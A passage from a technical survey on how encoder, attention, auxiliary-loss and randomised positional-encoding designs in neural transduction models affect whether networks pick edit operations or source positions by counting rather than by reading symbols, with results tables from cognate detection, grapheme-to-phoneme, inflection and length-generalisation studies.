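A network can count only if the part that chooses edit operations receives information about position. One way to discourage counting is therefore to limit what that part receives. Libovický and Fraser compared encoders that put different amounts of context into each symbol's vector:

| Encoder | What a symbol's vector can contain | Cognates, Indo-European (F1) | Cognates, Austro-Asiatic (F1) | Spelling to sound, character errors | Spelling to sound, wrong words | Spelling to sound, alignment (F1) |
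|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain symbol vectors | The symbol and its position | 78.5 | 47.8 | 20.9% | 67.5% | 55.7 |
| Convolutional | Also one neighbour on each side | 94.0 | 77.9 | 12.8% | 48.4% | 35.4 |
| Recurrent | Potentially the whole string | 96.9 | 84.0 | 7.8% | 31.9% | 44.7 |
| Transformer | Potentially the whole string | 87.2 | 69.9 | 10.7% | 41.8% | 33.3 |

For the alignment column, the substitutions in the most probable edit sequence count as links between letters and sounds, and are compared with the links found by a statistical alignment program. All the figures come from training without the extra penalty on cells far from the table's diagonal, so the recurrent encoder scores 96.9 here rather than 97.1.

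Plain symbol vectors give the most readable operations. If the model changes E to EH, a reader knows that it used a vector for E and not a summary of the whole word. But the model with plain vectors is much less accurate in English. It gets two thirds of the words wrong, while a standard recurrent network with attention gets 23.6% wrong, though the recurrent network's alignment score is just 24.5. The gap is smaller for Arabic names, where the character error rate is 31.7% for plain vectors and 24.1% for the recurrent encoder.

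A little context is nearly enough to identify cognates. The convolutional encoder processes only three symbols at a time but does about as well as a transformer that processes both strings together and outputs only yes or no (93.5). The edit model's own transformer encoder does worse than its recurrent one. Libovický and Fraser suggest that recurrent networks are built to process sequences in order, while a transformer has to learn this from its position vectors and may need more data.

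### What a narrow view rules out

A narrow view blocks one of the shortcuts described earlier, in which a network chooses its operations by counting and uses only the last cell to determine whether the strings match. With the convolutional encoder, the output at the last cell depends on at most the last three symbols of each string and their positions. CBBBC matches cbbbc but not abbbc, and the last three symbols are the same in both pairs, so the last cell gives the same output for both.

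Counting is still possible, because even the plain vectors include a position vector. The narrowest encoder therefore keeps the information needed for counting but omits the neighbouring symbols needed for the toy rule about runs of As. Removing the position vectors would be a direct test, but none of the reported comparisons does this.

In the transduction version, even the plain encoder uses attention over the whole source string, and both the query and the keys contain positions. The network could therefore learn to attend to the source position one after that of the latest target symbol, which is enough to copy by index.

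A good alignment score is not evidence against counting either. For "Endler" (EH N D L ER), counting changes the first five letters to the five sounds and deletes the R. Four of these five links are correct, which gives an F1 of 80, well above the plain vectors' average of 55.7. For "poke" (P OW K), counting gets every link right because the silent letter comes last. Words such as "knee" (N IY) would be a better test, because counting changes K to N and N to IY, and both links are wrong.

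### Why a full table of operations would not help

Another possible safeguard is to restore the full list of edit operations, which has 15 entries for the toy alphabets. But Libovický and Fraser argue that the network could still choose by position and use the symbol vectors only to look up the right entry.

In each cell, only three entries fit the current pair of symbols. For B and a, they are "delete B", "insert a" and "B to a". The following scores would be enough to pick out these three and then choose among them by position:

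- The fitting deletion: 40 + 20 × (i − j)
- The fitting insertion: 40 + 20 × (j − i)
- The fitting substitution: 50
- The other twelve entries: 0

In the first cell, "B to a" leads with 50 for BAAC and ac, and "B to b" leads with 50 for BAAC and bb. Both get a probability above 0.999, and the same happens in every later cell on the counting path, so both pairs score almost 1.

This network reads the symbols at every step, and the entry it selects changes whenever they change. A test for counting therefore has to check whether the kind of operation changes, because checking only whether the output responds to the symbols would miss the counting.

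The shorter list of four outputs also keeps everything a rule-following network needs. With the full list, such a network could reject BAAC and bb by giving probability to entries that don't fit the current symbols, since this probability does not pass into any cell. With the shorter list, it can give that probability to a single entry, the non-match output.

The argument shows only that the network could do this, and training might not find such a solution. It also depends on the vectors containing positions. Ristad and Yianilos's table guarded against counting only because every cell shared the same probabilities; its length did not help.

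### Committing to one source position

Other models make the link between source and target explicit. Yu, Buys and Blunsom (2016), in *Online Segment to Segment Neural Transduction*, assign each target symbol to one source position. The model reads the source from left to right and at each point either shifts to the next source symbol or emits a target symbol. If aⱼ is the source position for target symbol j, the probability of a target y for a source x is

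p(y | x) = Σₐ Πⱼ p(aⱼ | aⱼ₋₁, y₁…yⱼ₋₁, x) · p(yⱼ | aⱼ, y₁…yⱼ₋₁, x)

The sum runs over all alignments that never move backwards, so the model cannot return to a source symbol it has passed. A table much like α makes the sum efficient to compute. The candidates for the next symbol share one probability distribution, which rules out the counting solution of the matching model.

But a model can still choose a forward-moving alignment by index. The probability of emitting depends on one recurrent network that has read the source up to position i and another that has read the target symbols before step j. Both networks can count the symbols they have read. Suppose the model has learned to emit whenever i = j + 1 and to shift otherwise. The table compares this rule with the three toy rules and omits the end symbol.

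| Source | Source positions chosen by index | Output | Source positions under the three rules | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAC | 2, 3 | ac | 2, 3 | ac |
| CAB | 2, 3 | ab | 1, 2, 3 | cab |
| BAAC | 2, 3, 4 | aac | 2, 4 | ac |

Every alignment in the table moves forwards. The constraint therefore cannot distinguish the shortcut from the intended rule.

Yu and colleagues also tried a version in which the choice between shifting and emitting ignores both the symbols and the position. Its constant emission probability is the total length of the training targets divided by the total length of the training sources and targets. For the pairs BAC–ac, BCB–cb and BACB–acb, this is 7/17, or 0.41. The alignment has a 41% chance of staying where it is, a 24% chance of moving one place and a 14% chance of moving two. The model cannot use these alignment probabilities to count or to follow the symbols.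 In generating headlines from the first sentences of news articles, this version scored 27.0 for word overlap with the real headlines, compared with 30.2 for the version with learned decisions.

In the same paper, an alignment fixed entirely by index did very well at inflecting words, such as turning the German "Abgang" into "Abgängen". The model, by Manaal Faruqui and colleagues, feeds the i-th source character into the decoder at step i. Yu and colleagues describe it as a special case of their own model with a diagonal alignment. It averaged 96.2% accuracy over seven datasets, compared with 95.3% for Yu and colleagues' best model. Yu and colleagues' model was slightly ahead on the two Finnish datasets, which have the longest words, but well behind on German verbs (92.1% against 97.7%).

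A word and its inflected form usually share most of their letters in the same order, so the index often points to the right place. When it does not, the diagonal model's decoder can also use a summary of the whole word. High accuracy from this model therefore does not show that the index alone was enough.

### Alignments that may jump

Wu, Shapiro and Cotterell (2018), in *Hard Non-Monotonic Attention for Character-Level Transduction*, drop the forward-only constraint. Each target symbol still comes from exactly one source position, but that position can be anywhere in the source. For example, in the Micronesian language Pingelapese, the verb "mejr" becomes "mejmejr", so a model that copies the verb's letters has to go back to the start after the first "mej".

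With four source symbols and two target symbols, there are 4², or 16, possible alignments, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the target. Wu and colleagues avoid listing them by making each choice of position independent of the earlier choices once the earlier target symbols are known:

p(y | x) = Πⱼ Σᵢ p(aⱼ = i | y₁…yⱼ₋₁, x) · p(yⱼ | aⱼ = i, y₁…yⱼ₋₁, x)

For BAAC and ac, this means two sums of four terms instead of one sum over 16 alignments. Ordinary soft attention averages the source vectors before predicting a symbol. This hard attention predicts separately from each source position and then averages the predictions, so no single prediction can blend vectors from two positions.

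The table shows results for the larger networks. The forward-only model is a different design, by Roee Aharoni and Yoav Goldberg.

| Attention | Spelling to sound, wrong words | Transliteration, correct words | Inflection, correct words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 28.6% | 40.5% | 92.2% |
| Hard, any position | 28.2% | 41.1% | 93.6% |
| Hard, forwards only | 29.9% | 40.1% | 92.8% |

The hard model could jump but rarely did. On the pronouncing dictionary, only 103 of its 113,438 predictions (0.09%) had crossing links. Wu and colleagues suspect that the forward-only model did worse for another reason, since it cannot combine several source symbols to produce one target symbol.

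Forbidding backward jumps would therefore have changed little about what the unconstrained model learned. Hard attention doesn't prevent counting either, because the model chooses a source position by comparing a recurrent decoder state with recurrent encoder states, all of which can contain a position index.

*Overcoming Non-monotonicity in Transducer-based Streaming Generation* (2024) combines the two approaches in a later design for translating while the source is still arriving. The method estimates how likely the model is to have read up to each source position when it writes a given target symbol. It then averages the attention that the model would give to the source read so far in each case. The model can return to earlier source symbols but cannot use those it has not yet read.

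### Separate attention for content and location

Ordinary attention can find a source position only if the vectors encode that position. *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (Dubois, Dagan and colleagues, 2019) argues that recurrent networks provide this information through an internal counter, which is unlikely to work on longer strings. The paper therefore adds a second attention mechanism that uses only locations.

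Location attention rescales the source positions so that the first is 0 and the last is 1, and places a bell curve over them. The centre of the curve is a weighted sum of three quantities:

- the average position of the previous attention
- the size of one step, 1/(n − 1) for a source of n symbols
- the constant 1, which marks the end of the source

The decoder moves one symbol to the right by adding one step to the previous position, and it reads the last symbol by using only the constant. The narrowest curve has a width of 0.27/n, so a neighbouring position gets at most about 0.1% of the peak's height, whatever the string's length. With softmax attention, by contrast, a fixed lead in the match score gives the best match a smaller share of the attention as the string grows.

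The final attention is a mixture of the two mechanisms, where the decoder computes the weight g at each step:

attention = g × location attention + (1 − g) × content attention

Dubois and colleagues tested the design on chains of lookup tables. If table t1 turns 000 into 110 and table t2 turns 110 into 100, the source "000 t1 t2" becomes "000 110 100". At each step, the model must apply the next table in the source to its latest output, so the output step determines where to read. Training used up to four tables and testing up to nine. With the best ordinary attention mechanism, accuracy fell from 100% to 0% when the source was three symbols longer than in training. Location attention did much better but still made errors.

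Everything the model wrote before the end symbol was correct, but it often wrote that symbol too early. Dubois and colleagues infer that the decoder counts its output steps and becomes more likely to stop once the count exceeds the lengths seen in training. A separate location mechanism had improved how the model read the source, but it did not prevent counting elsewhere in the network.

A harder version of the task placed up to ten irrelevant tables before an exclamation mark. The model had to find the mark by content and then continue by location. In the example that Dubois and colleagues show, the trained model used content attention to get past the irrelevant tables and then moved one place at a time. But on this version and on one with the source reversed, the model got no more than 40% of whole outputs right with one extra table, and no more than 5% with two. Much of this drop in accuracy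 came from the model ending its output too early.

### Moving forward one step at a time

Ray Chowdhury and Caragea kept location attention but restricted how it moves, which limits the errors the decoder can make. In their one-step attention, the centre moves forward from its previous position by between zero and one place. Their monotonic attention also allows larger forward steps. Both can switch to a reversed copy of the encoded source for tasks that run backwards.

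They trained recurrent networks on strings of 5 to 10 digits and tested them on longer ones. One test was repeated copy, the task described earlier that turns 2 5 8 into 2 5 5 5 8 8 8 8 8. Another was its inverse, which turns the long string back into 2 5 8. The table gives the median percentage of fully correct outputs over five runs.

| Attention | Copy, length 100 | Reverse, length 100 | Repeated copy, length 15 | Repeated copy, length 100 | Inverse, length 15 | Inverse, length 100 |
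|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content only | 0 | 0 | 19.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Relative | 100 | 0 | 43.1 | 0 | 75.9 | 0 |
| Relative, with reversal | 100 | 100 | 33.4 | 0 | 69.8 | 0 |
| Location, after Dubois and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 79.6 | 0 | 99.4 | 0 |
| One-step | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Monotonic | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |

Relative attention copies perfectly but fails at repeated copy, where the distance to the correct source position depends on the digits. One-step attention can handle this by staying in place while it repeats a digit. For 2 5 8, starting from the first digit, the steps are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The network still has to count the copies, but only up to five, and it restarts the count at each new digit. This helps explain why accuracy holds up on strings ten times longer than those in training.

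The inverse task requires larger steps. After reading the first 5 in 2 5 5 5 8 8 8 8 8, the model has to move three places to reach the first 8, which one-step attention cannot do. Monotonic attention can, but its extra freedom lowers its accuracy on other tasks. On length-11 chains of lookup tables, it was right 29.9% of the time, compared with 100% for one-step attention.

Another task, similar to the toy rule about runs of As, requires the model to reduce each run of identical digits, of any length, to a single digit. Monotonic attention got 98.3% of outputs right at length 15 and 75% at length 100. One-step attention got 51% right at length 15 and none at length 30.

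Neither mechanism prevents copying by index. On the restricted toy training set, the decoder can start at the first symbol and move forward one place before every output. This gives the right output for every training string but turns CAB into ab. One-step attention also makes the intended rule harder to express than the shortcut. For BAAC, the rule requires a two-place jump from the first A to the C. One-step attention can produce the right output only if the encoder has already moved the information about the C or a content mechanism helps.

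Adding content attention can lower or raise accuracy, depending on the task. When Ray Chowdhury and Caragea mixed it into one-step attention, copying accuracy at length 15 fell from 100% to 2.6%, since content could only distract from the right position. On SCAN, a dataset that turns short commands into sequences of actions, the same change raised accuracy on longer sequences from 15.4% to 29.5%. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea acknowledge that most of their synthetic tasks need only location, so their results provide little evidence about how well content and location attention work together.

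Text-to-speech is a natural application, because speech follows the text in order but each sound takes a different amount of time. *Robust and Unbounded Length Generalization in Autoregressive Transformer-Based Text-to-Speech* (2024) uses one layer to track a position in the text that only moves forward, with attention based purely on location. Later layers use content to work out the details around that position.

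### Separating "what" from "where" inside a transformer

Rotary encoding, which let Singh and colleagues' transformer find a fixed distance in strings three times longer than those in training, does not fully separate position from content. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, show this by treating each pair of numbers in a query or key as an arrow with a length μ and a direction φ. For a query at position t and a key at position s, the match score is a sum of terms of the form

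μ_q μ_k cos((s − t)θ + φ_k − φ_q)

The directions φ depend on the symbols, so a different symbol can change the distance at which the score peaks. If θ is 0.1 radians per position and φ_k − φ_q is 0.3, the peak is three places back instead of at the current position. An alternative, PoPE, replaces φ_k − φ_q with a learned constant that is the same for all symbols. Content then affects only the size of each term, and position affects only the cosine.

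One experiment compared rotary encoding with PoPE on a task that requires combining content and position. Given a string, one of its symbols and an offset such as −3, the model has to output the symbol three places to the left of the given one. Rotary encoding reached 11.2% accuracy and PoPE reached 94.8%. PoPE's advantage in language modelling was much smaller. In a model with 774 million parameters, it lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 15.85 to 15.45. PoPE makes position easier to combine with content, but it does not stop a network from relying on position alone.

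Another option is to apply rotary encoding to only some of the numbers in each query and key, which also makes it easier to measure whether a head uses content or position. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) examines a head that matches closing brackets to their opening brackets. Of the 256 numbers in its queries and keys, 64 are rotated and 192 are not. The head's attention peaked at the correct opening bracket in 17.6% of cases, compared with 15.3% using only the unrotated numbers and 0.04% using only the rotated ones. Swapping in a key for a different type of bracket from the same position in another string cut the average attention to that position from 0.18 to 0.06. The head therefore relied mainly on content, even though positional information was available.

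Matching by content can still depend on the position encoding. Han and colleagues trained transformers to find the previous occurrence of a symbol and output what followed it. Accuracy on longer strings ranged from 0.26 to 0.84 depending on the encoding, because an induction head also needs another head that attends to the position immediately before.

Other recent changes make positional reading more reliable on long strings. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces the softmax with a function that can give irrelevant symbols a weight of exactly 0, so they take no attention away from the right one. On strings four times longer than those in training, this raised accuracy at reversing them from 0% to 96.4%. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, transformers trained to copy strings of up to 100 binary digits did much better on longer strings when a two-dimensional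 version of rotary encoding replaced the standard one.

### When the encoder does the aligning

*Aligner-Encoders* (Stooke, Prabhavalkar and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case of reading by index in speech recognition. The decoder produces the first piece of text from the encoder's first vector, the second piece from the second vector, and so on, with no attention over the recording. The training loss excludes encoder vectors beyond the length of the text, so the encoder has to move the relevant information to the front.

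The model's accuracy was close to that of a standard system that sums over all alignments. On LibriSpeech, a corpus of read English, its word error rate was 2.3% on the easier test set and 5.1% on the harder one, compared with 2.1% and 4.6% for the standard system. In one 17-layer encoder, attention stayed close to each sound's original place in the early layers, and the move to the front happened almost entirely in layers 14 and 15. When a recording was one and a half times longer than any in training, the encoder aligned only part of it, and the end of the text was missing.

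The complete model relies on content, even though its last stage, the decoder, reads by index. People speak at different speeds, so the encoder has to use the sounds themselves to determine where each piece of text belongs.

The same division of labour is possible in Libovický and Fraser's matching model when its encoder covers the whole string. For BAAC, the encoder could apply the three toy rules itself and store an a in the first vector and a c in the second. The network could then substitute twice and delete twice, as in the counting solution, but use the non-match output whenever a stored letter differs from the target. The network would accept ac and reject bb for the right reason, but its edit operations would still appear to turn B into a and A into c.

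## Extra losses and varied positions in training

A designer can also change how the network is trained without changing its structure. An extra loss can reward particular edit operations or attention patterns, and random position numbers can change what the network learns about position. The methods in this section mostly try to change how a model gets from a source to its correct target, while binary cross-entropy on non-matching pairs trains a model to reject those pairs.

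### A penalty on distance from the diagonal

In early tests, Libovický and Fraser found that their model tended to avoid substitutions and produce the target through a hard-to-read mixture of insertions and deletions. To discourage this, they added an "interpretability loss":

Σᵢ Σⱼ |i − j| · α(i, j)

A cell on the diagonal of the prefix table adds nothing to the penalty, and a cell three places away adds three times its value. The penalty has a weight of 0.1, compared with 1.0 for the main losses. Libovický and Fraser note that it assumes source and target strings of similar length.

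On spelling-to-sound conversion, the penalty raised the recurrent model's alignment F1 from 44.7 to 48.9. The other encoders gained between 2.7 and 5.5 points. The recurrent model's character error rate fell from 7.8% to 7.3%, but its share of wrong words rose from 31.9% to 33.3%. In cognate detection, the penalty made almost no difference.

In the transduction version, a network can also lower the penalty by making its predictions worse. With three target letters, it has seven outputs: three insertions, three substitutions and one deletion. Only three of these fit any given cell, and the probability given to the rest is left out of the table. If the network always gives each output a probability of 1/7, the values in the table therefore shrink from cell to cell. For BAAC and ac, the value in the last cell is then only 0.004 and the penalty is 0.15, compared with a penalty of 5 for a network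 that puts 1 in the cells allowed by the three toy rules and 0 elsewhere.

Libovický and Fraser therefore added the term −log α for the last cell. This term is 5.6 for the flat network and 0 for the one that follows the rules. With equal weights, the two terms sum to 5.7 for the flat network and 5 for the other, so flattening no longer gives a lower loss. The binary cross-entropy loss in the matching version already includes the same term for matching pairs.

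The penalty is itself positional, because the factor |i − j| does not depend on the symbols. On pairs of equal length, the counting solution substitutes along the whole diagonal, where the penalty is 0. It incurs a penalty for the 1s it puts in all the other cells, but a network can remove those without reading any symbols. For equal lengths, the network only has to produce the non-match output whenever i and j differ. For unequal lengths, it also needs the position where the shorter string ends. The table gives the penalty for both forms of counting and for the three rules.

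| Network | BAAC and ac | CBC and cbc |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with 1 in every cell | 10 | 8 |
| Counting, with 0 in cells off its path | 3 | 0 |
| The three rules | 5 | 0 |

For BAAC and ac, the trimmed counting solution has a lower penalty than the intended rule, which has to leave the diagonal immediately to delete the initial B. The penalty therefore doesn't reliably discourage counting. It could even raise the alignment F1 of a network that chooses operations by position, since letters and sounds often line up near the diagonal.

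### Removing losses in transliteration

Libovický and Fraser also measured how much each loss contributes to Arabic-to-English transliteration, using the recurrent encoder:

| Training loss | Character error rate | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| All losses | 22.5% | 77.4% |
| Without expectation-maximisation | 68.2% | 93.5% |
| Without next-symbol likelihood | 27.2% | 81.1% |
| Without the −log α term | 23.5% | 79.2% |

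Expectation-maximisation matters most by far, probably because the next-symbol loss gives equal weight to the predictions from all source positions. When the trained model generates a string, it weights those predictions by the values in the prefix table, which the next-symbol loss does little to train.

More surprisingly, removing next-symbol likelihood raised the error rate by less than five points, even though the prefix table alone allows a network to give several targets a score of 1. Training evidently did not end in that degenerate solution, at least under Libovický and Fraser's settings.

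Removing the −log α term made little difference, perhaps because the expectation-maximisation loss also discourages flat distributions. The one-point gap is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.3 between runs. These error rates don't measure whether the model chose its operations by position.

### Supervising attention

The most direct way to control where a network reads is to give it the right source position at every step. *Learning compositionally through attentive guidance* does this with an extra loss,

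−(1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ a(i, t) log â(i, t)

where T is the length of the target, â(i, t) is the attention that the network gives to source position i at output step t, and a(i, t) is 1 for the right position and 0 for the others. If the right position gets 0.8 of the attention, that step costs 0.22. If it gets 0.1, the step costs 2.3.

The researchers tested this on chains of lookup tables. Training covered eight tables, alone and in pairs, but left out some inputs and some pairs. Two of the tables appeared only on their own. Ordinary recurrent networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but averaged no more than 30% on the held-out data, whatever their size. Guided networks were almost perfect on new inputs and did slightly worse with the two tables that never appeared in a pair during training.

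When the researchers sharpened an unguided network's attention, they saw no similar improvement, so the benefit did not come just from concentrating attention on fewer symbols. Baan, Leible and colleagues (2019), in *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks*, confirmed the advantage on lookup tables. They also found noticeable differences between the weights and activations of guided and unguided networks with the same architecture.

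On longer chains, the guided networks' attention spread out and their accuracy fell rapidly. When the researchers replaced the computed attention with the correct attention, accuracy was almost always perfect, even on very long chains, so the networks could still apply the tables but could no longer find the right one.

For the source "001 t2 t1", the attention targets are the first, second and third symbols. Here, as in symbol rewriting, the loss trains a network to read by index, as the designer intends.

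It would do the same in the restricted toy training set, where every source starts with B and has no two As in a row. The attention targets are positions 2 and 3 for BAC and positions 2, 3 and 4 for BACB. A network that copies by index satisfies all these targets. CAB would expose it because the target positions are 1, 2 and 3, but the ordinary loss would also penalise the network's wrong output on CAB. Guidance can make such a counterexample more effective only if the training set contains one.

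Attentive guidance also needs an alignment for every training pair. These alignments could come from a statistical aligner, like the one Libovický and Fraser used to score alignments, but the network would then learn the aligner's mistakes too.

### Rewarding attention that moves forward

Rios, Amrhein and colleagues (2021), in *On Biasing Transformer Attention Towards Monotonicity*, use a loss that needs no alignments. It only assumes that source and target run in roughly the same order. If mₜ is the average source position that the network attends to at step t, n is the source length and T is the target length, the loss is

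Σₜ max(0, (mₜ − mₜ₊₁ + δn/T) / n)

The designer chooses δ. When δ is 0, the loss penalizes only backward moves. When δ is 1, attention has to advance by n/T places at every step to avoid a penalty, so it follows the diagonal from the start of the source to the end.

The table shows results with and without the loss. For transformers, it covers every attention head that reads the source. BLEU measures how closely the output's wording matches a reference text.

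| Task | Recurrent, without | Recurrent, with | Transformer, without | Transformer, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling to sound, wrong words | 28.8% | 28.6% | 27.8% | 28.0% |
| Transliteration, correct words | 39.5% | 40.0% | 42.1% | 41.3% |
| Inflection, up to 10,000 pairs per language, correct words | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.1% | 95.0% |
| Inflection, 1,000 pairs per language, correct words | 78.2% | 74.1% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
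| Swiss German to standard German, BLEU | 33.4 | 33.3 | 32.8 | 32.2 |

With the loss, the transformer's attention stayed in place or moved forwards at 82% of steps in transliteration, up from 69%. Accuracy hardly changed, except that recurrent networks dropped four points on inflection with little data. Applying the loss to only one head per layer slightly improved the transformer on spelling-to-sound conversion (27.7% of words wrong) and on the smaller inflection task (81.7% correct), but lowered its dialect score to 31.6.

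The loss can cause errors in dialect conversion. In one sentence, the verb stands near the end in Swiss German but must come second in standard German. The ordinary transformer attended ahead to the verb, but the transformer with the loss on all its heads attended along the diagonal and missed it.

This loss also has a degenerate solution. When δ is 0, it does not penalize attention that never moves, and transformers trained on inflection ended up attending to the same source position at every step. Rios and colleagues raised δ to 0.1 for that task, which adds a small penalty when attention stays in place. Attention dropout, which randomly removes attention links during training, made the degenerate solution more likely, so they switched off whole heads instead.

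Copying by index always moves forward, so with δ at 0 the loss does not penalise it. With δ at 1, the loss rewards a purely positional pattern and may penalise the intended rule. For example, BCAAA becomes ca under the three toy rules. If the model keeps the first A of the run, it reads positions 2 and 3, an advance of one place. The loss requires an advance of 5/2 places, so the penalty for this step is (2 − 3 + 2.5) / 5, or 0.3.

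### Predicting progress through the output

An auxiliary task asks the network to predict something besides the target. Jiang and Bansal (2021), in *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks*, chose two countdowns for SCAN. The command "walk left thrice" becomes "turn left, walk" three times, with these countdowns:

| Output step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
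|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | turn left | walk | turn left | walk | turn left | walk |
| Repetitions still to come | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Actions left in this repetition | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If yₜ is the action at step t and uₜ and vₜ are the two countdown values, training in effect minimises

−Σₜ [log p(yₜ) + log p(uₜ) + log p(vₜ)]

Each prediction depends on the command and on everything the network has already written in all three sequences. At test time, the network has to produce the countdowns itself.

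Jiang and Bansal designed their extra losses after looking at the errors of a modified transformer that has two vectors for each input word, one for its grammatical role and one for its meaning. The command "jump around left twice" calls for eight repetitions of "turn left, jump", but the transformer sometimes wrote twelve, the correct number for "thrice", which it had seen in training, and sometimes eleven.

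In one test, training outputs had at most 22 actions and test outputs had at least 24. The transformer got none of the longer outputs right without the two countdowns and all of them right with both. On the development data, the first countdown alone gave 0.8% accuracy and the second alone gave 24.6%. In three other tests, which used familiar words in new combinations, average accuracy rose from below 8% to between 90% and 99.9%.

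When trained on only 5% of the training examples, all annotated with countdowns, the network got 99.7% of the longer development outputs right. When Jiang and Bansal added the other 95% of examples without countdowns, accuracy fell to 60.5%. They suggest that the extra examples encouraged the network to memorise whole commands.

The network still counts, but the count now depends on the command. The first countdown should start at 2 for "thrice" and 1 for "twice", and the network can't predict this from the output index alone. Small counts that restart with every repetition are also easier to extend to long outputs than one count that keeps growing.

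Jiang and Bansal could generate the countdowns automatically because they knew SCAN's grammar. For natural language, someone would have to approximate the grammar first. The gains were much smaller on a related dataset that sets commands in a grid world, where accuracy rose from 14.0% to 28.0% on one test and from 2.0% to 4.9% on another.

For the toy problem, a comparable auxiliary task would be to predict how many source symbols the model skips before each output symbol. The correct counts are 1, 0 for BAC and 1, 0, 0 for BACB, but 0, 0, 0 for CAB and 1, 1 for BAAC. On the restricted training set, a network could predict these counts from the output step without reading any symbols, so this task would not rule out copying by index either.

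Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, also trained networks to write out intermediate steps. The networks had to track the state of a simple machine as it reads a string. Ordinary transformers learned to combine many steps in parallel, which worked at the training lengths but poorly on longer strings. Writing out the states, together with a bias towards recent symbols, led them to learn a step-by-step solution.

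### Random position numbers

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, change the position numbers themselves. At each training step, their method

1. picks a string length n between 1 and the longest training length, N;
2. draws n different numbers at random from 1 to L, where L is larger than any length in the test;
3. sorts the numbers and gives the j-th symbol the position encoding of the j-th number.

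With L = 2048, the four symbols of BACB might get the encodings for positions 212, 900, 1377 and 1805. The next training step uses new positions. Test strings get their positions in the same way, so a longer string has no positions that were absent from training.

Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. The table gives the average accuracy (in %) of the best of 30 runs, before and after randomising the positions. Guessing gives 50% on every task except sorting, where it gives 20%.

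| Task | Relative | Rotary | Learned absolute vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 58.3 → 95.1 | 51.9 → 69.9 | 50.7 → 52.9 |
| Copy a string | 51.7 → 75.1 | 50.9 → 68.9 | 50.8 → 53.0 |
| Find the missing symbol in a copy | 54.0 → 100 | 56.5 → 88.7 | 51.0 → 52.7 |
| Binary addition | 54.3 → 64.5 | 50.4 → 60.2 | 49.8 → 61.7 |
| Odd or even number of 1s | 51.8 → 52.2 | 51.3 → 52.3 | 50.3 → 52.6 |
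| Sort | 91.9 → 100 | 30.6 → 99.6 | 25.9 → 99.5 |

The method raised accuracy by an average of 12 points across all 15 tasks. On the missing-symbol task, it passed 90% accuracy about 35 times faster than training on strings of up to 500 symbols did.

Randomising the indices gives every learned position vector some training, which, as Singh and colleagues point out, removes the problem of untrained vectors. The last column of the table shows that this is not always enough, since the networks still barely beat guessing at copying and reversing. One possible reason is that a learned vector has no built-in relation to its neighbours, so the network has to learn the order of 2,048 separate vectors.

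The method also requires the designer to know the length of the longest test string in advance, and if L is very large, the network sees each index too rarely. Ruoss and colleagues add that the method does nothing about attention weakening in longer strings.

### Later versions

Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, remove the need for a maximum length. In training, they draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each symbol, sort the numbers and multiply them by 1,000 to get the positions. At test time, they space the positions evenly over the same range, so the positions in a longer string are closer together but stay within it.

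With sine and cosine encodings, this method copied strings twice as long as those in training with about 80% accuracy. A transformer without a position encoding reached only about 20% at one and a half times the training length. Shimizu and colleagues also report that the whole-number sampling of Ruoss and colleagues needed more training steps to fit the same task.

In one variation, the training positions were drawn from a bell curve, but the test positions were still evenly spaced. Copying accuracy on longer strings fell from 83.7% to 0%. Spacing the test positions to match the bell curve brought it back to 81.9%. The network had learned to rely on how closely the positions were packed, even though the positions differed from one training string to the next.

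*Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (Mehta, Yin and Durrett, 2026) applies random positions to large language models. It combines YaRN, a method that adjusts rotary encoding for longer texts, with random positions from a range that grows during training. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on texts of up to 8,000 tokens. The task was to combine three facts scattered through a long text.

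| Training | Accuracy up to 8,000 tokens | At 16,000 | At 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 95.1% | 92.5% | 63.0% |
| YaRN | 90.5% | 89.5% | 67.2% |
| Random positions | 82.9% | 84.9% | 72.8% |
| Two chunks with a random gap in their positions | 92.4% | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| YaRN with random positions and a growing range | 91.4% | 93.8% | 83.9% |

Random positions alone helped at 128,000 tokens but lowered accuracy on shorter texts. The combined method avoided most of that drop. Growing the range during training also helped. On a different benchmark, sampling from the full range from the start lowered average accuracy beyond the training length from 72.7% to 66.5%.

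### Familiar positions can still be informative

Random sampling trains the network on large indices, but the network can still use position to find where to read, because sorting the indices preserves the order of the symbols. In BACB, the second symbol's index averages about 820, with a standard deviation of about 410. The index alone is a poor guide to the symbol's place, but the network can find the symbol with the lowest index and then move to the one with the next lowest.

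On the restricted toy training set, a network can learn to skip the symbol with the lowest index and copy the rest in order. This shortcut fits BAC, BCB and BACB with any sorted indices, but still turns CAB into ab. Random positions could even make the shortcut more reliable by extending it to long strings that start with B and have no two As in a row.

The counting solution can also survive. If the source and target take their indices from the start of the same random list, the second source symbol and the second target symbol share an index, such as 900, and every comparison between the strings gives the same result as before. Separate lists would break this link, but the matching model could still give every pair probability 1, because it only has to avoid the non-match output.

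Randomising position indices weakens shortcuts that need exact indices. In the trigger task of Kawata and colleagues, the positional shortcut relied on a link from position 9 to position 5. Random indices would spread that link over many pairs of numbers, while the induction head's link would stay the same. This should favour the induction head in their one-layer network, although they did not test it.

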